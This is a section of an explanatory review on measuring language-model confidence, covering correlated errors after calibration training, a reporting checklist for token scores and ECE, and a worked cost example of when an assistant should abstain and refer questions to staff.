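### Why agreement means less after training

Suppose that a probe and a model's original stated confidence each give high confidence to 20% of wrong answers. If their errors are independent, both will be high for only 4% of wrong answers, so it is worth checking both. If developers then train the model to state the probe's output, both will be high for nearly 20%, and the second check adds almost nothing. More generally, if the errors of two measures have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$, the error of their average has a variance of

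$$\frac{1+\rho}{2}\,\sigma^2$$

Averaging halves the variance when the errors are unrelated and achieves nothing when they are identical.

Xi and colleagues found that each trained model stayed closest to the measure used to train it, including that measure's mistakes. On the 13.4% of questions where the probe's score was far higher than the answer's frequency, the frequency underestimated accuracy by 38 points, and the model trained on sampling agreement had the same error. The measures also failed to detect firm misconceptions. When the original model chose the same wrong option however the options were ordered, every measure stayed high, with the probe at 0.67. The measures therefore shared some errors even before training, as expected of measures taken from one model.

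The same problem arises with other targets. *Direct Confidence Alignment* (Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues, 2025) trains stated confidence to match token probabilities, and *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) moves it in small steps toward a version of P(True). *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) judges a model's report by whether the wording matches the model's own confidence, so a model could meet this standard perfectly and still be badly overconfident.

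Close agreement after such training shows that the training worked. To check whether the figures are right, developers need labelled questions that they didn't use for either the probe or the model. They should also retest their other measures. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tracked 12 measures in six models through further training and found that the best measure could change from one pass through the data to the next.

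### A procedure for measuring confidence

Developers who can't retrain a model, or want to keep its measures separate, can still measure its confidence more carefully by first deciding what they want to predict. If they want to withhold wrong answers, they need the probability that an answer is correct, and must test each measure against an answer key. If they want to predict whether the model will keep its answer, they should test each measure against the model's later decisions. Kumaran found that stated confidence predicted those decisions better than it predicted correctness, so the best measure for one purpose may be a poor choice for the other.

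Asking for the model's confidence only after it has answered prevents the request from changing the answer. In a conversation with several questions, this means collecting all the answers first or starting a new conversation for each question. Researchers can also ask for confidence in a separate context, but they have to decide whether to present the answer as the model's own, and that choice can change the reported confidence considerably. There is little direct evidence that asking afterwards improves results.

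Asking for confidence in a second format can reveal problems that the first one hides. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) examined 1,260 responses about child welfare from six models. In 331 cases, the model replied "N/A" when asked for a percentage but chose a confidence category when offered a list. The reverse happened only four times. A researcher who asked only for percentages might have concluded that the models had no confidence to report in those cases. If two formats rank the same answers differently, the researcher should compare each ranking with which answers were correct before relying on either. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) reports that collecting more estimates is not a dependable remedy. The evidence also doesn't show that checking several formats leads to better decisions.

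The case for reading token scores in the prompt where they will be used is much stronger, because Kim and Kang changed the context while keeping the answers fixed. If a model scores its own answer to decide whether to give it, the right context is the prompt that produced the answer. Answers from elsewhere tend to get lower scores in that prompt, so a cut-off set on the model's own answers won't suit them. The experiments covered short answers from open models, and the effect could differ for long replies.

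A team that trains a probe on a model's hidden states should compare it with a classifier that sees only the words of the prompt. If the two do equally well on new questions, the team doesn't need the hidden states. It should also report AUROC alongside ECE, since a constant forecast can have a perfect ECE. When it compares two confidence measures, it should give an interval for the difference between them, commonly calculated with the bootstrap. The team draws questions at random from the test set, allowing repeats, to make a new set of the same size, then recalculates the difference. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Both measures must use the same draw each time, because an unusually hard draw affects both. Without such intervals, Kim and Kang would have counted 13 cases, not 8, in which the scoring context changed which measure had the better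 AUROC.

Kim and Kang turned their results into a reporting checklist. It asks researchers to state:

- the prompt and decoding method that produced the answer
- which answer they scored, which should be the model's own and not the reference answer
- the full text before the answer when they read its token score
- how they combined the token probabilities
- how they decided whether an answer was correct
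- how they calculated ECE, with a ranking measure such as AUROC beside it
- intervals for the difference between measures
- the source and exact wording of any answer they supplied for the model to rate

Some of these choices matter far more than others. The table shows how much, on average, each choice changed the difference in ECE between stated confidence and the token score.

| Choice | Average change |
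|---|---|
| Bare question or original prompt | 0.287 |
| Lenient or exact marking, after the bare question | 0.181 |
| Lenient or exact marking, after the original prompt | 0.005 |
| All answer tokens or only the first | 0.054–0.060 |
| Method of calculating ECE | 0.004–0.027 |

Exact marking accepts fewer answers, so measured accuracy falls. After the bare question, token scores were mostly too low and stated confidence was too high, so lower accuracy made token scores look better and stated confidence look worse. After the original prompt, both were too high, and stricter marking made both look worse by about the same amount. A team should therefore check some of the marking by hand, as Ghosh and colleagues did with 200 answers. The researchers disagreed with the automatic marking on five, all correct mathematics answers that it had rejected because of their format.

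None of these studies tested the whole procedure against a simpler one, so its total benefit is unknown.

### An example: when should a model abstain?

In an invented example, a company's assistant can answer a customer's question or refer it to a member of staff. A referral costs $4, a wrong answer costs $20 to put right, and a right answer costs nothing. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, the assistant should give it when

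$$20(1-p) < 4, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > 0.8$$

The team therefore wants the probability of correctness. It collects 4,000 past questions with known answers and divides them into four equal sets. It trains a probe and a word classifier on the first set. It then tries every cut-off for each measure on the second set and keeps the cut-off with the lowest total cost, so it doesn't have to assume that a raw score is a probability. It compares the measures on the third set, where the model's answers are right 70% of the time. The assistant always answers first, and the team reads token scores using the same prompt that customers will use.

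| Policy | Answers given | Wrong answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 1,000 | 300 | $6,000 |
| Refer everything | 0 | 0 | $4,000 |
| Stated confidence above 80% | 940 | 260 | $5,440 |
| Stated confidence, fitted cut-off | 500 | 70 | $3,400 |
| Word classifier | 540 | 60 | $3,040 |
| Token score | 560 | 56 | $2,880 |
| Probe | 570 | 54 | $2,800 |
| Sampling agreement, ten answers | 600 | 48 | $2,560 |

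Taking stated confidence at face value costs more than referring every question, because the model states more than 80% confidence on nearly every question. A fitted cut-off makes stated confidence useful, but the other measures do better. Sampling agreement has the lowest cost in the table, but that figure leaves out the nine extra answers it needs per question. At five cents each, they add $450 and bring the total to $3,010. Sampling would be cheaper than the token score only if an extra answer cost less than about 3.6 cents.

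The probe saves eight cents per question compared with the token score. Suppose the two lead to different decisions on 130 questions. The token score lets through 60 answers that the probe would stop, 16 of them wrong, and the probe lets through 70 that the token score would stop, 14 of them wrong. The difference in cost is $4 or $16 either way on each of these questions, and zero on the remaining 870. The standard error of the saving is therefore about ten cents per question, and the 95% interval runs from 11 cents in favour of the token score to 27 cents in favour of the probe. The team chooses the token score, which needs neither hidden states nor labelled training questions. It estimates the token score's cost on the fourth set, because the estimate from the third set may be too low, since picking the best of several measures favours one that did well partly by chance.

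The assistant's answers are now right 90% of the time (504 out of 560). The 80% rule applies to answers exactly at the cut-off, and most of the answers given are well above it, so the higher accuracy doesn't mean that the cut-off is too strict.

The team could instead describe the costs in the prompt and let the model decide when to abstain, but models often respond poorly to stated penalties and can be very sensitive to the wording. In preliminary tests for *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5 7B kept nearly all its answers under permissive prompts and withheld nearly all of them under stricter ones. A cut-off applied outside the model is easier to control. If the cost of a wrong answer rises to $40, the required probability becomes 90%, and the team can find the new cut-off from the questions it has already labelled.

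A confidence measure needs recalibrating on new labelled questions if the prompt, the model or the mix of questions changes. When Xi and colleagues applied a probe trained on trivia to mathematics problems, it still ranked the answers usefully, but its scores no longer matched the chance that an answer was right. A cut-off chosen on the trivia questions could therefore have accepted too many wrong answers or rejected too many right ones.
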